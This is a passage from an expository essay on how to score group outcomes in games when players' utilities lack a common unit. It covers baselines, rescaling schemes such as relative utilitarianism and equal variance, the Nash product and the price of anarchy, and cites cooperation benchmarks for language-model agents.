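| Sum at the worst equilibrium in pure strategies | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Average sum under random play | −1.67 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sourbut and colleagues use the total at the worst equilibrium as the baseline when they measure how well a group of agents works together. Their measure is the share of the gap between this baseline and the best attainable total that the group closes when each agent chooses a best response. An option that only one player has and would never use doesn't affect the baseline. But if both players can sabotage, both doing so is an equilibrium, because neither can prevent the disaster by changing only their own choice. The baseline falls to −200 and mutual defection scores 0.98 again. We could exclude this equilibrium because sabotage is never better than defecting, but we would need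 a general rule for which equilibria to count.

The example of two friends who have lost each other in a crowd shows why that choice matters. Suppose each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Both going to the fountain is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the gate. Each gives a sum of 2, the highest possible. If we count only these two equilibria, the baseline equals U and every score is undefined. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each friend tosses a coin, with an expected sum of 1. If we include it, meeting scores 1 and failing to meet scores −1. Sourbut and colleagues considered only pure strategies in their experiments because they knew of no method that could find all the mixed equilibria in large games.

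A random-play baseline doesn't require finding equilibria, but it does little to reduce the influence of disasters. In the original game, the average sum is 4.5 when both players choose each option equally often. When the row player can sabotage, a random row player does so a third of the time, and the average falls to about −64. The baseline also depends on how we list the options. If we split defection into two options, such as defecting with the left hand and with the right, random players defect more often.

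*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* suggests measuring gains from the outcome in which each player chooses the action with the least bad worst case. In the original game both players defect, because defecting guarantees each of them at least 1. But once the row player can sabotage, the column player's worst case is −100 whatever he does. The rule then no longer determines his choice, so the baseline could be 2, the sum when both defect, or 5, the sum when only the row player defects.

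The simplest approach is to divide the total by the highest attainable total, which makes zero the baseline. *ToMPO* (2025) evaluates language-model agents partly by comparing their total payoff in the final round with the highest total possible. Disastrous options can't affect this ratio, but adding a constant to someone's payoffs can. The ratio therefore makes sense only if the payoffs have a meaningful zero, as money earned does but von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs don't.

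With any of these baselines, the score still depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If we measure from the equilibrium and multiply the row player's payoffs by 10, the baseline is 11 and the best sum is 50. Her lone defection scores 1 again, and mutual cooperation scores 22/39, or 0.56.

### When the players share a unit

Sometimes utilities have a common unit and the modeller can list the options clearly. *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009) treats devices that share a radio network as players. When a device's utility is the rate at which it sends data, the sum is the network's total data rate, which engineers have reason to care about whatever they think about comparing people's wellbeing. But according to the paper, a total doesn't show how much worse the network does when devices choose for themselves than it would under central control.

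The worst-to-best score gives that comparison. If the total could be anything from 10 to 50 megabits per second, a network that reaches 40 scores 0.75, and engineers know that better coordination could add at most another quarter of the range. They can also use the score to compare rules for the same network. Since L and U stay the same, a rise of 0.1 always means another 4 megabits per second, and the average score over many days ranks the rules in the same order as the average total.

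The score cannot show how the data is divided between the devices. The wireless paper describes a set of outcomes in which two devices' rates add up to the same total, so all of them have the same score. It also warns that the sum can be an unfair measure of a network's energy efficiency.

Tewolde and colleagues use a trust game in which an unequal division gets a perfect score. The first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the second player gets 20. If the first player doesn't invest, the payoffs are either 4 each or 6 and 2. The payoffs therefore sum to 20 if the first player invests and 8 otherwise, so investment gives a score of 1 whether or not the second player shares. Yet an investor whose partner keeps everything would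 have been better off not investing.

Similarly, Tewolde and colleagues note that some kinds of contract rule out outcomes with less than the highest total utility but can leave the players with very unequal shares.

A utilitarian can reply that this is no defect. If the payoffs measure wellbeing, they already reflect that extra money does less good for someone who has plenty, and 20 units for one person are worth as much as 10 for each of two. The reply is consistent, but it is a moral view that a reader of the score may not share. Reporting the lowest payoff as well would show the difference, since it is 10 when the second player shares and 0 when he doesn't. But to use that number, we have to compare the players' levels of wellbeing as well as their gains.

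### Averaging scores over several games

Within one game, a higher score always means a higher total, but when we average scores over games with different stakes, a higher average can go with a lower total. Suppose two groups play ten games for money. In nine games the worst and best totals are $4 apart, and in the tenth they are $4,000 apart. The first group reaches the best total in the nine small games and the worst in the large one, so its average score is 0.9. The second group gets halfway in every game, so its average is 0.5. But the first group has earned $36 more than the minimum, while the second has earned $2,018 more.

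Averaging also allows an unused option to change which group has the higher average. Suppose two pairs each play the running game twice. The first pair cooperates only in the first round and the second pair cooperates only in the second, so both average 0.5. If sabotage is added as an option in the first round, the first pair still scores 1 and 0, but the second pair's mutual defection in that round now scores 0.98, which raises its average to 0.99. The first round's score is now almost the same whether or not players cooperate, so the average depends almost entirely on the second round.

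In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the payoffs in their four games before averaging the results, so that 0 is what a player gets when everyone defects and 1 is what she gets when everyone cooperates as much as possible. In these games, the average of the players' rescaled payoffs equals the worst-to-best score, because the sum of payoffs is lowest when everyone defects and highest when everyone cooperates fully. On this scale, the models averaged 0.07 with no help and 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments to each other.

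A single model's score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because the model may do worse than it would if everyone defected or better than it would if everyone cooperated. Without an arrangement to support cooperation, GPT-4o averaged −0.13. With binding payments, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14. These scores measure how individual models fared, so a model that scores above 1 hasn't necessarily made the group better off.

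Moving from universal defection to full cooperation gains each player 0.5 points in the public goods game, 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the traveler's dilemma and 6 in the trust game. Rescaling turns each of these gains into 1, so one extra point per player adds 2 to the score in the public goods game but only 1/6 in the trust game.

Normalising each game's score before averaging is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether an arrangement works across different kinds of dilemma, since the trust game shouldn't dominate merely because its designers chose larger payoffs. But the average then measures the fraction of the available gains that players achieve in a typical game, not how much they gain overall.

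To measure the overall gain, we could weight each game's score by its range, U − L. This gives the total gain over all the games as a fraction of the highest possible total. In the ten games for money, the first group would score 36/4,036, or less than 1 per cent, and the second would score 50 per cent. If we weighted the games in *CoopEval* by the points each player stands to gain, the trust game would have 57 per cent of the weight and the public goods game 5 per cent. Weighting by range requires a unit common to the games as well as to the players. Dollars meet that requirement, but points in the trust game and the public goods game have no agreed value outside their own games.

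## What happens if each player's payoffs are rescaled before adding?

To calculate a worst-to-best score, we add the players' payoffs and then rescale the total, so the units chosen for each player's payoffs determine how much that player counts. We could instead rescale each player's payoffs before adding them.

The simplest way to do this is 0–1 rescaling, which sets each player's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. If uᵢ(x) is player i's payoff at outcome x, and mᵢ and Mᵢ are her lowest and highest payoffs in the game, her rescaled payoff is

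vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ)/(Mᵢ − mᵢ)

Relative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of these rescaled payoffs. A player who is indifferent between all the outcomes has a range of 0, so the formula gives 0/0 for her. We can leave her out of the sum, since she has no preference to count.

### Rescaling the running game

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoffs run from 0 to 5. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by k, she gets 3k from mutual cooperation and her range becomes 5k, so her rescaled payoff is 3k/5k, or 0.6, whatever k is. If we add a constant to her payoffs, it cancels when we subtract her lowest payoff.

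| Outcome | Row player, rescaled | Column player, rescaled | Sum for any k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Row player defects alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column player defects alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Mutual cooperation now has the highest sum for every k. An analyst can no longer favour the row player by writing her preferences in larger numbers.

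The rescaled payoffs come from the players' choices between gambles. But when we add them, we also assume that going from the worst payoff to the best matters equally for each player. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the players' weights. Relative utilitarianism sets each player's weight to 1 divided by the range of that player's original payoffs.

### Deriving the rule from axioms

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They argue that we can learn how strongly someone prefers x to y from her preferences alone only by looking at how she compares x and y with other alternatives. Arrow's independence condition forbids using those comparisons, so they weaken it, mainly by letting social preferences respond to the intensity of people's preferences.

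They assume that each person, and society as a whole, has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over gambles. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, compare their axioms with those in an earlier paper by Dhillon. The main axioms are outlined below.

- **Anonymity.** If two people swap preferences, society's preferences stay the same.
- **Weakened independence.** Call an outcome redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as some gamble over the remaining outcomes. If people change their minds only about redundant outcomes, which stay redundant, society still ranks the remaining outcomes in the same way.
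- **Monotonicity.** Roughly, one more person's support for an outcome can't count against it.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in people's preferences shouldn't make society's preferences jump.

Relative utilitarianism violates the simplest version of continuity, so the condition has to be worded carefully. Börgers and Choo give an example with three outcomes, which one person values at 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another at 0, 0.5(1 − ε) and 1. The sums are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. For any positive ε, society strictly prefers the second outcome and would accept any gamble that raises its probability, but at ε = 0 society is indifferent between all three.

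In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) thought that continuity had no clear ethical meaning, and replaced both it and monotonicity with a condition on groups. If society is divided into two groups and the collective preferences of both rank one gamble above another, society's preferences must do the same. Börgers and Choo later found errors in her published proof and did not know whether the errors could be fixed.

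Börgers and Choo's own derivation shows more clearly what each axiom contributes. They begin with a planner who respects unanimous preferences and therefore, by Harsanyi's theorem, maximises a weighted sum of utilities. They then ask how much probability the planner would move from one person's best outcome to her worst in order to move a little probability from another person's worst outcome to his best. The answer is a ratio of probabilities, so it doesn't depend on anyone's utility scale. Harsanyi's premises allow this ratio to vary in any way with people's preferences, and Börgers and Choo restrict it in three steps.

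1. **Separability.** The exchange rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. The planner can't give someone extra weight because everyone else disagrees with her, even to protect a minority.
2. **Invariance.** The exchange rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant outcomes. The planner then can't give someone less weight for having what she considers bad taste.
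3. **Anonymity.** The planner treats everyone alike, so everyone's weight is equal.

A condition about redundant outcomes rules out judgements of taste. Suppose someone has two equally good favourites, and everyone else also considers the second as good as some gamble over the rest. The second favourite is then redundant, so she can come to dislike it without changing her weight. With enough outcomes, a series of such changes can turn one set of preferences into a completely different one while her weight stays the same.

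The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people, and it excludes some combinations of preferences. It therefore doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two players. Börgers and Choo show that a planner who satisfies the axioms must be a relative utilitarian, but they don't claim that a planner ought to satisfy them.

Dhillon observes that her axioms assume no comparisons between people but lead to full comparability. She thinks that if one axiom is responsible, it must be anonymity. Marchant (2019), in *Utilitarianism without Individual Utilities*, makes a similar point about his own axioms. The rule assigns the same numbers to two people who have the same preferences over gambles, although one might gain more wellbeing than the other.

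Anonymity alone doesn't determine the scale, however. Marchant notes that we could also run each person's scale from 0 to the number of levels she distinguishes among the outcomes, and still treat people symmetrically. This would give more weight to voters who draw finer distinctions, as in Luce and Raiffa's example of the two voters and the hundred candidates. The condition on redundant outcomes excludes this scale, because drawing more distinctions among redundant outcomes mustn't increase a person's weight.

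In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) give a derivation that does apply to the prisoner's dilemma. They measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another by the difference between her rescaled payoffs. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the planner must be indifferent too.

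If only the row player defects, rather than only the column player, she gets her best outcome instead of her worst, and he gets his worst instead of his best. Their opposing preferences both have a strength of 1, so the planner must be indifferent between the two outcomes. Since Harsanyi's premises already require a weighted sum, the two weights on the rescaled payoffs must be equal.

This argument is short because the axiom contains most of the conclusion. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that strength could be measured in other ways, such as by the square root of the difference, and that their reasons for preferring their own measure are contentious.

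### Options that nobody would choose

Suppose option X gives two players payoffs of (1, 0), and option Y gives them (0, 1). After 0–1 rescaling, the sum is 1 for each option. Now add an option Z that gives (−3, 0). The first player's payoffs run from −3 to 1, so her rescaled payoffs are 1 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0 for Z. The second player's rescaled payoffs for X and Y don't change.

| Options available | Sum for X | Sum for Y |
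|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 1 |
| X, Y and (−3, 0) | 1 | 1.75 |
| X, Y and (0, −3) | 1.75 | 1 |
| X, Y and both extra options | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Neither player prefers Z to X or Y. But Z is so bad for the first player that including it widens her payoff range from 1 to 4, so the gap between X and Y counts only a quarter as much for her. Adding an option equally bad for the second player would shift the result in the first player's favour.

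With 0–1 rescaling, an unused option can change which outcome comes first. This is worse than its effect on the worst-to-best score, where it changed the scores but not the order of the outcomes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the row player can also injure herself, which gives her −100 and the column player 0. Her range becomes 105 while his remains 5. The rescaled payoffs then sum to 1.58 if both cooperate and 1.95 if only the column player defects, so a planner maximising the sum would have him defect while she cooperates. Any new option that gives her less than −2.5 and doesn't change his range has this effect, because it cuts her weight to less than two thirds of his. The same threshold applied when we multiplied her payoffs by k.

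Whether this is a defect depends on which options we should use to set the scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) derives two versions of relative utilitarianism. One rescales over the menu, meaning the options available in the present decision. The other rescales over all options that could have been available, whether or not they are on the menu.

Each version weakens a different one of Arrow's assumptions. If we rescale over the menu, the ranking of X and Y can change when Z becomes available. Peitler and Schlag defend this with an example from Sen. A guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl may take one when there are two, so a third option can reasonably affect how we compare the others. If we rescale over all possible options, adding Z to the menu doesn't change the ranking of X and Y, but the ranking depends on what people think of outcomes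 that aren't available.

Peitler and Schlag defend the second version with an example from David Pearce. Someone must choose between x and y for five children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If we rescale over these two options alone, each child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0. With only two options, this is the same as majority voting, so x wins by 4 to 1.

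If the possible outcomes also include the death of each of the first four children, losing the toy barely lowers their rescaled payoffs. Option y is then worth nearly 1 to every child, or almost 5 in total, against 4 for x. Neither option involves these deaths, but including them in the scale shows how little one toy matters.

The example makes a strong case against rescaling over a short menu, but rescaling over a wider set requires a list of everything that could have happened. Peitler and Schlag criticise a different approach by Yves Sprumont because it lets the planner pick the relevant options and so justify nearly any decision. Their own theorem takes the set of possible alternatives as given, so someone must still choose it. If the list includes injuries for the row player but not for the column player, the row player loses influence in every decision.

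### Does everyone have equal stakes?

In the earlier traffic example, the poor tenant would lose 2,000 units of wellbeing under one route, and the rich owner would lose 1,000 under the other. If we rescale over these two options, each person's loss becomes 1 and the options tie. They would still tie if the owner had only one unit to lose. Rescaling therefore removes real differences in what people stand to lose, along with the arbitrary k in the payoff table.

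Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that one popular theory of welfare leaves us no other way to compare people. In this theory, a person's welfare is how well the world matches her preferences, whatever she feels about it. Her utility then only shows where she is in her own preference ranking.

Suppose two people are both at the bottom of their preference rankings. Hausman argues that neither has less of what they want than the other, because neither could have any less. Anyone who insists that one is worse off must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how miserable she feels. The same goes for two people at the top. If each person's preferences fit a bounded von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the only correct comparison sets everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1. Other writers had defended this zero-one rule as a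 fair way to treat people, but his argument doesn't use fairness as a premise.

Hausman finds the resulting comparisons implausible. Someone who can imagine great bliss has a higher top to her ranking, so her actual life is further below it, and the rule counts her as worse off than an unimaginative person in the same circumstances. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one participant objected that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best matter as much as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. Hausman argues that we need to compare people's welfare, and that if preference satisfaction supports only comparisons like these, welfare must be something else.

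Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible theories. But Hausman's case seems strong against the view that welfare is only position in a ranking. To say that the tenant has more to lose than the owner, we have to appeal to something other than how far each would move between their own best and worst outcomes.

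Even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't support rescaling the payoffs of a single game. His scale covers everything a person has conceived of, and he distinguishes it from one that runs between the best and worst available options. The row player's worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be the worst thing she can imagine.

Karni and Weymark defend equal stakes as a moral principle instead. They treat people as if everyone had the same capacity for wellbeing, even if this is false, and don't claim to have measured anyone's wellbeing. They cite Robbins, who thought the assumption of equal capacity rested on an ethical principle. They add that even if we could measure wellbeing objectively, a sum of those measurements would depend on differences in capacity, which may not be morally attractive.

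This is a good answer to Robbins's Brahmin, but a much less convincing one to the tenant. The Brahmin claims a greater capacity for happiness, whereas the tenant claims only that this decision matters more to her than to the owner. Two people may have the same capacity for happiness over a whole life and still have very different amounts at stake in a particular decision. It would be unfair, for example, for a hospital to give a sprained ankle the same weight as a heart attack. The principle is more attractive when we rescale over a wide range of possible lives, or when people have a right to an equal say however much they care, as in an election.

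### Equal totals and equal variances

Computer scientists who study how to divide items often use a different scale, on which each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1. Aziz (2019) describes this unit-sum assumption in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. If nobody dislikes any item and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, getting nothing is worth 0 and getting everything is worth 1, so unit-sum gives the same result as 0–1 rescaling over every possible division.

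The two methods differ when a group has to choose one option from a list. Suppose player 1 wants A and is indifferent between B, C, D and E. Player 2 would be equally happy with B, C or D, and equally unhappy with A or E. The table compares A with B under three kinds of rescaling. The third, equal variance, subtracts each player's average utility and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread around that average.

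| Rescaling | Player 1's gain from A instead of B | Player 2's loss | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Unit-sum | 1 | 1/3 | A |
| Equal variance | 2.5 | 2.04 | A |

The case for unit-sum is that each player has one vote, and player 2 has chosen to split his three ways. But he may have three acceptable options only because the organisers listed three versions of the same proposal, in which case their list reduces his influence.

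Unit-sum also requires a meaningful zero. Suppose we add 10 to the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, then divide each player's payoffs by their total over the four outcomes. The column player's lone defection now has a higher sum (0.76) than mutual cooperation (0.60). When people divide items, getting nothing is a natural zero, but most games have no such outcome.

Even in the division of items, rescaling can make someone worse off when there is more to share. Suppose that three players give the items a, b and c these values before rescaling:

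| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Player 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 9 | 30 |

If only a and b are available, player 1's unit-sum value for a is 0.6, the highest of the three, so she gets it. Player 3 gets b. When c is added, player 1's value for a falls to 6/20, or 0.3, while player 2's stays at 0.5. Maximising the total now gives a and b to player 2, c to player 3, and nothing to player 1. Aziz acknowledges the general problem, citing a proof that maximising the sum of normalised utilities conflicts with resource monotonicity, the requirement that nobody lose when there is more to divide.

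Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 for rescaling each player's utilities to have equal variance. He later defended this method with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, including as a way to weigh moral theories that share no scale. Rescaling to 0–1 sets a player's unit using only her best and worst outcomes, so one extreme option can change her weight on everything else. Variance depends on all the options. If the players' utilities are uncorrelated across the options, equal variance makes each player's utilities equally correlated with the total, which is one way of giving everyone equal influence.

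However, irrelevant options can still affect the result. If we add (−3, 0) to X and Y and give everyone's utilities equal variance, player 1's preference for X counts for 0.59 and player 2's preference for Y counts for 2.12, so Y wins again. Calculating the variance also requires weighting each option. If every option gets the same weight, listing one twice changes everyone's average and spread, but not their best and worst outcomes.

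### Exaggerated reports

So far we have assumed that the planner knows everyone's preferences, but in practice people often report them. Aziz mentions that normalising prevents one crude manipulation. If the planner maximises the sum of unscaled reports, someone can get every item by reporting enormous values for all of them. Rescaling each person's reports to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, because the rescaled values stay the same even if someone multiplies all their reports by a million.

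But a player can still lie about the options in between. Suppose that two players value three options as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Total if player 1 reports 0 for B | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |

Honest reports choose B. If player 1 reports 0 for B instead of 0.6, the choice is A, which she prefers.

Range voting works this way, with voters scoring every option on a fixed scale, here 0 to 1, and the highest total winning. Player 1 knew how player 2 would report, but voters who don't know how others will vote also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose each extra point for an option raises its chance of winning by the same small amount and lowers the other options' chances equally. A voter then gains by raising the score of any option she likes more than her average across the options and lowering the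 score of any she likes less, so she does best by giving the first group 1 and the second 0.

Player 1's average is 0.53, so if she is uncertain in this way, she should raise her score for B from 0.6 to 1. If she knows player 2's report, she should lower it to 0. Either way, she has no reason to report a number in between. When everyone reasons like this, range voting becomes approval voting, in which voters mark each option as acceptable or not. Even if a planner could read people's real preferences, so that nobody could lie, a person would still gain influence by coming to hold more extreme views.

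Equal variance discourages such exaggeration. A voter who pushes her scores to the extremes increases their spread, so we divide them by a larger number. In the same model of an uncertain voter, the benefit she gets from her report is proportional to the correlation between her reported and true utilities, which is highest, at 1, when she is honest. Player 1 gets 92 per cent of the benefit of an honest report if she reports 1, 1 and 0, and 80 per cent if she reports 1, 0 and 0.

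This result holds only if everyone agrees on how likely each option is to win and we use those probabilities to calculate the variance. If player 1 knows player 2's report, she can still gain by lying. After equal-variance rescaling, B wins by 1.55 to 0.67 if both players report honestly. If she reports 0 for B, A wins by 0.95 to 0.68.

Jameson Quinn, an expert on voting methods, has objected that real voters' beliefs about who will win differ greatly. He thinks the strategic voting this method encourages is particularly harmful compared with that under other kinds of rescaling. For example, a voter who thinks only two candidates have a chance will use nearly all her influence to separate those two. Range voting, by contrast, tends towards approval voting, which is a fairly good method in its own right. The objection seems right for elections, because we should judge a voting method by the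 outcomes it produces when people vote as they actually do. It is weaker when a planner can observe preferences directly.

### A guarantee without comparisons

Aziz lists several other reasons why researchers on voting and allocation normalise utilities. Normalising keeps the results from depending on anyone's scale, and it gives everyone an equal say. It also allows results to be stated as the share of their greatest possible happiness that each person gets, rather than as an amount. In some settings, a utility between 0 and 1 can represent the probability that someone will like an item, which makes the scale itself meaningful.

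Another reason for normalising is technical, and Aziz calls it somewhat self-serving. Researchers want to prove that a voting rule always gets reasonably close to the highest possible total, but without normalisation they usually can't. Suppose one voter ranks a above b, another ranks b above a, and the rule sees only these rankings. If the rule picks a, the first voter might value a at 1 while the second values b at a million, so the rule could miss almost all of the highest possible total. If each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, the first voter must value a at 1/2 or more. The total for a is then at least 1/2 and the total for b at most 3/2, so the best total is never more than three times what the rule achieves.

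Critics can object that such results hold only for normalised utilities, and that adding utilities requires comparisons between people. Aziz answers both objections with a guarantee that requires no such comparisons. Suppose utilities are never negative, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. An outcome is α-Pareto optimal if no other attainable outcome would still make someone better off and nobody worse off after we multiplied everyone's utility in that other outcome by α. At α = 1 this is ordinary Pareto optimality.

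Aziz shows that any outcome that reaches a fraction α of the highest normalised sum is α-Pareto optimal. If it weren't, there would be another outcome whose utilities, multiplied by α, were at least as high as the first outcome's for everyone and higher for someone. The other outcome's sum, multiplied by α, would then exceed the first outcome's sum, which contradicts the assumption that the first outcome reaches a fraction α of the highest sum. The outcome also remains α-Pareto optimal however one player's utilities are rescaled, since multiplying them by ten, for example, multiplies both sides of her comparison by ten.

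In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection reaches 0.4 out of a possible 1.2, or a third, so it is 1/3-Pareto optimal. We can check this without adding the players' payoffs, because each player gets exactly a third of what they get from mutual cooperation. This is still true at k = 10, where the payoffs are (10, 1) for mutual defection and (30, 3) for mutual cooperation. The fraction still depends on the zero points, so adding 10 to everyone's payoffs raises it from 1/3 to 11/13.

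The guarantee answers the critics because it applies to people's real utilities without comparing them. But it gives no reason to prefer normalised utilities to any others. Aziz's proof works for any set of positive weights, so a planner who uses k = 10 and maximises her own sum also gets a perfect guarantee. Her choice, the row player's lone defection, is Pareto optimal, but so are mutual cooperation and the column player's lone defection. The players disagree about which of these three outcomes is best, and the guarantee gives no basis for choosing among them.

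## Can group outcomes be judged without a common unit?

We can make some judgements about a group without comparing its members' utilities. A change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. We can identify one from each player's own ranking of the outcomes, so the units and zeros of their utility scales don't affect the judgement.

But this test ranks very few pairs of outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it ranks only one of the six pairs, placing mutual cooperation above mutual defection. Moulin points out that when people divide a single good that they all want more of, every division is Pareto optimal, including one that gives everything to one person. Larger groups agree even less often. If a third person joins the prisoner's dilemma, and her preferences are the exact reverse of the row player's, no change is a Pareto improvement, so we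 can no longer rule out even mutual defection.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The Nash product can rank outcomes when people's interests conflict. It multiplies the players' gains over a baseline outcome d, which usually represents what happens if they fail to cooperate. For two players, the product at outcome x is

(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d))

If mutual defection is the baseline in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, and the product of the gains is 4. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10 raises her gain to 20 and the product to 40. The 10 multiplies the whole product at every outcome, rather than just one term as in a sum, so the outcomes stay in the same order. Adding a constant to her payoffs has no effect, because it cancels when we subtract the baseline.

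In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) used this rule to work out what two rational people should expect from a bargain. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack at 1, their gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

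Nash says that the utility scales in this example are arbitrary. If we multiply Jack's numbers by ten, the sum is highest when Bill hands over everything he owns and gets at most the pen in return, but the original swap still has the highest product.

When players can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount, maximising the Nash product maximises the total and divides the gain equally. In the earlier game with side payments, the best outcome gave one player 10 and the other −3, and without an agreement both got 0. The first player would therefore pay the second 6.5, leaving each with 3.5.

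### Nash's axioms

Nash assumes that both people could gain from an agreement and that they can agree to any lottery over the available outcomes. He then places four conditions on the solution.

- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- **Efficiency.** No other available agreement is better for both people.
- **Symmetry.** If the possible gains are the same for both people, they gain equally.
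- **Independence.** If they would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they would also choose it from a smaller set that still contains it.

Only the Nash product meets all four, and the proof is short.

1. Find the agreement with the highest product, and rescale each person's utility so that each gains exactly 1 from it.
2. No available agreement now gives a total gain above 2. If one did, a lottery that mixed in a small chance of it would have a product above 1.
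3. Draw a large square around all the possible pairs of gains, symmetrical between the two people, with one side along the line where the total gain is 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require a gain of 1 each.
4. That agreement is available in the original, smaller set, so independence requires it there too.

Maximising the product of people's gains also implies an exchange rate between their utilities. The agreement that maximises the product also maximises the sum of gains if we count each person's gain from that agreement as one unit. In the barter example, Bill's 12 units count for as much as Jack's 5. This rate depends on the baseline and the available options, but not on the scale the analyst chooses for each person's utility. The rule would select the same swap even if Jack badly needed the things he received and Bill hardly cared about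 his.

If there is a real common unit, ignoring it can lead to a lower total utility. In the earlier example of a divided resource, each unit of the resource was worth 0.2 to the first player and 1 to the second. Measured from a baseline where neither has anything, maximising the Nash product splits the resource equally. The total utility is then 0.6, whereas giving everything to the second player would yield 1.

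Nash justified symmetry as an expression of equal bargaining skill, which differs from an equal moral claim. Moulin treats the product of utilities as a measure of welfare, and reports that no other collective utility function is independent of each person's scale. He applies it to people who share a radio and each like only one station. Suppose seven like one station and three like another. Maximising the sum of utilities means playing the majority's station all the time, but if we multiply the three fans' utilities by ten, it means playing only their station. Maximising the Nash product gives the stations 70 and 30 per cent of the time in either case, so nobody gains by claiming to love music more than the others do.

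### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists and engineers often want to know how much a group loses when its members choose for themselves. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the highest attainable welfare divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, the price of anarchy in the running game is 6/2, or 3. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by ten raises it to 50/11, or about 4.5, although both players still defect.

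*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player example in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves this ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. With the Nash product, the ratio is 9/4 before and after the change. A prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs gives these figures.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Sum after tripling row's payoffs | Product | Product after tripling |
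|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| Row player defects alone | 4, 1 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Column player defects alone | 1, 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Engineers design tolls and incentives to make the price of anarchy as low as possible. If this ratio depends on an arbitrary unit, the design that looks best also depends on that unit.

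Shilov and colleagues measure each player's payoff as a surplus over a baseline in which nobody gets any of the resource, and assume that every other outcome gives every player a positive surplus. Their argument for multiplying these surpluses uses a weaker form of Arrow's independence condition, which lets the ranking of two outcomes also depend on one reference outcome. If players' units and zeros can't be compared, this condition, together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, leads to a weighted Nash product, in which each surplus is raised to a power and the powers add up to 1. These powers are the weights. They can represent priorities or bargaining power, and are equal only if the rule must also treat everyone alike.

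With two equal players, each exponent is 1/2, so welfare is the square root of the product. The price of anarchy in the example is then 3/2 instead of 9/4, which is easier to interpret because each player's surplus is 3/2 times as large under mutual cooperation. But taking the square root changes the ratio without changing the ranking of outcomes, so the size of the ratio is partly a matter of convention even after the units have cancelled.

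The usual method for proving limits on the price of anarchy, called smoothness, compares sums of payoffs and so depends on units as well. Shilov and colleagues replace it with a version for products. Let W(s) be the weighted product of the players' surpluses when they use strategies s. Let D(s, s′) be the same product for the surpluses they would get if each of them, acting alone, switched from her part in s to her part in s′. A game is multiplicatively smooth if, for every s and s′,

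D(s, s′) ≥ W(s′)^λ × W(s)^(1 − λ) / Λ

where Λ is at least 1 and λ is above 0 and at most 1. The exponents on the right add up to 1, so rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies both sides by the same amount.

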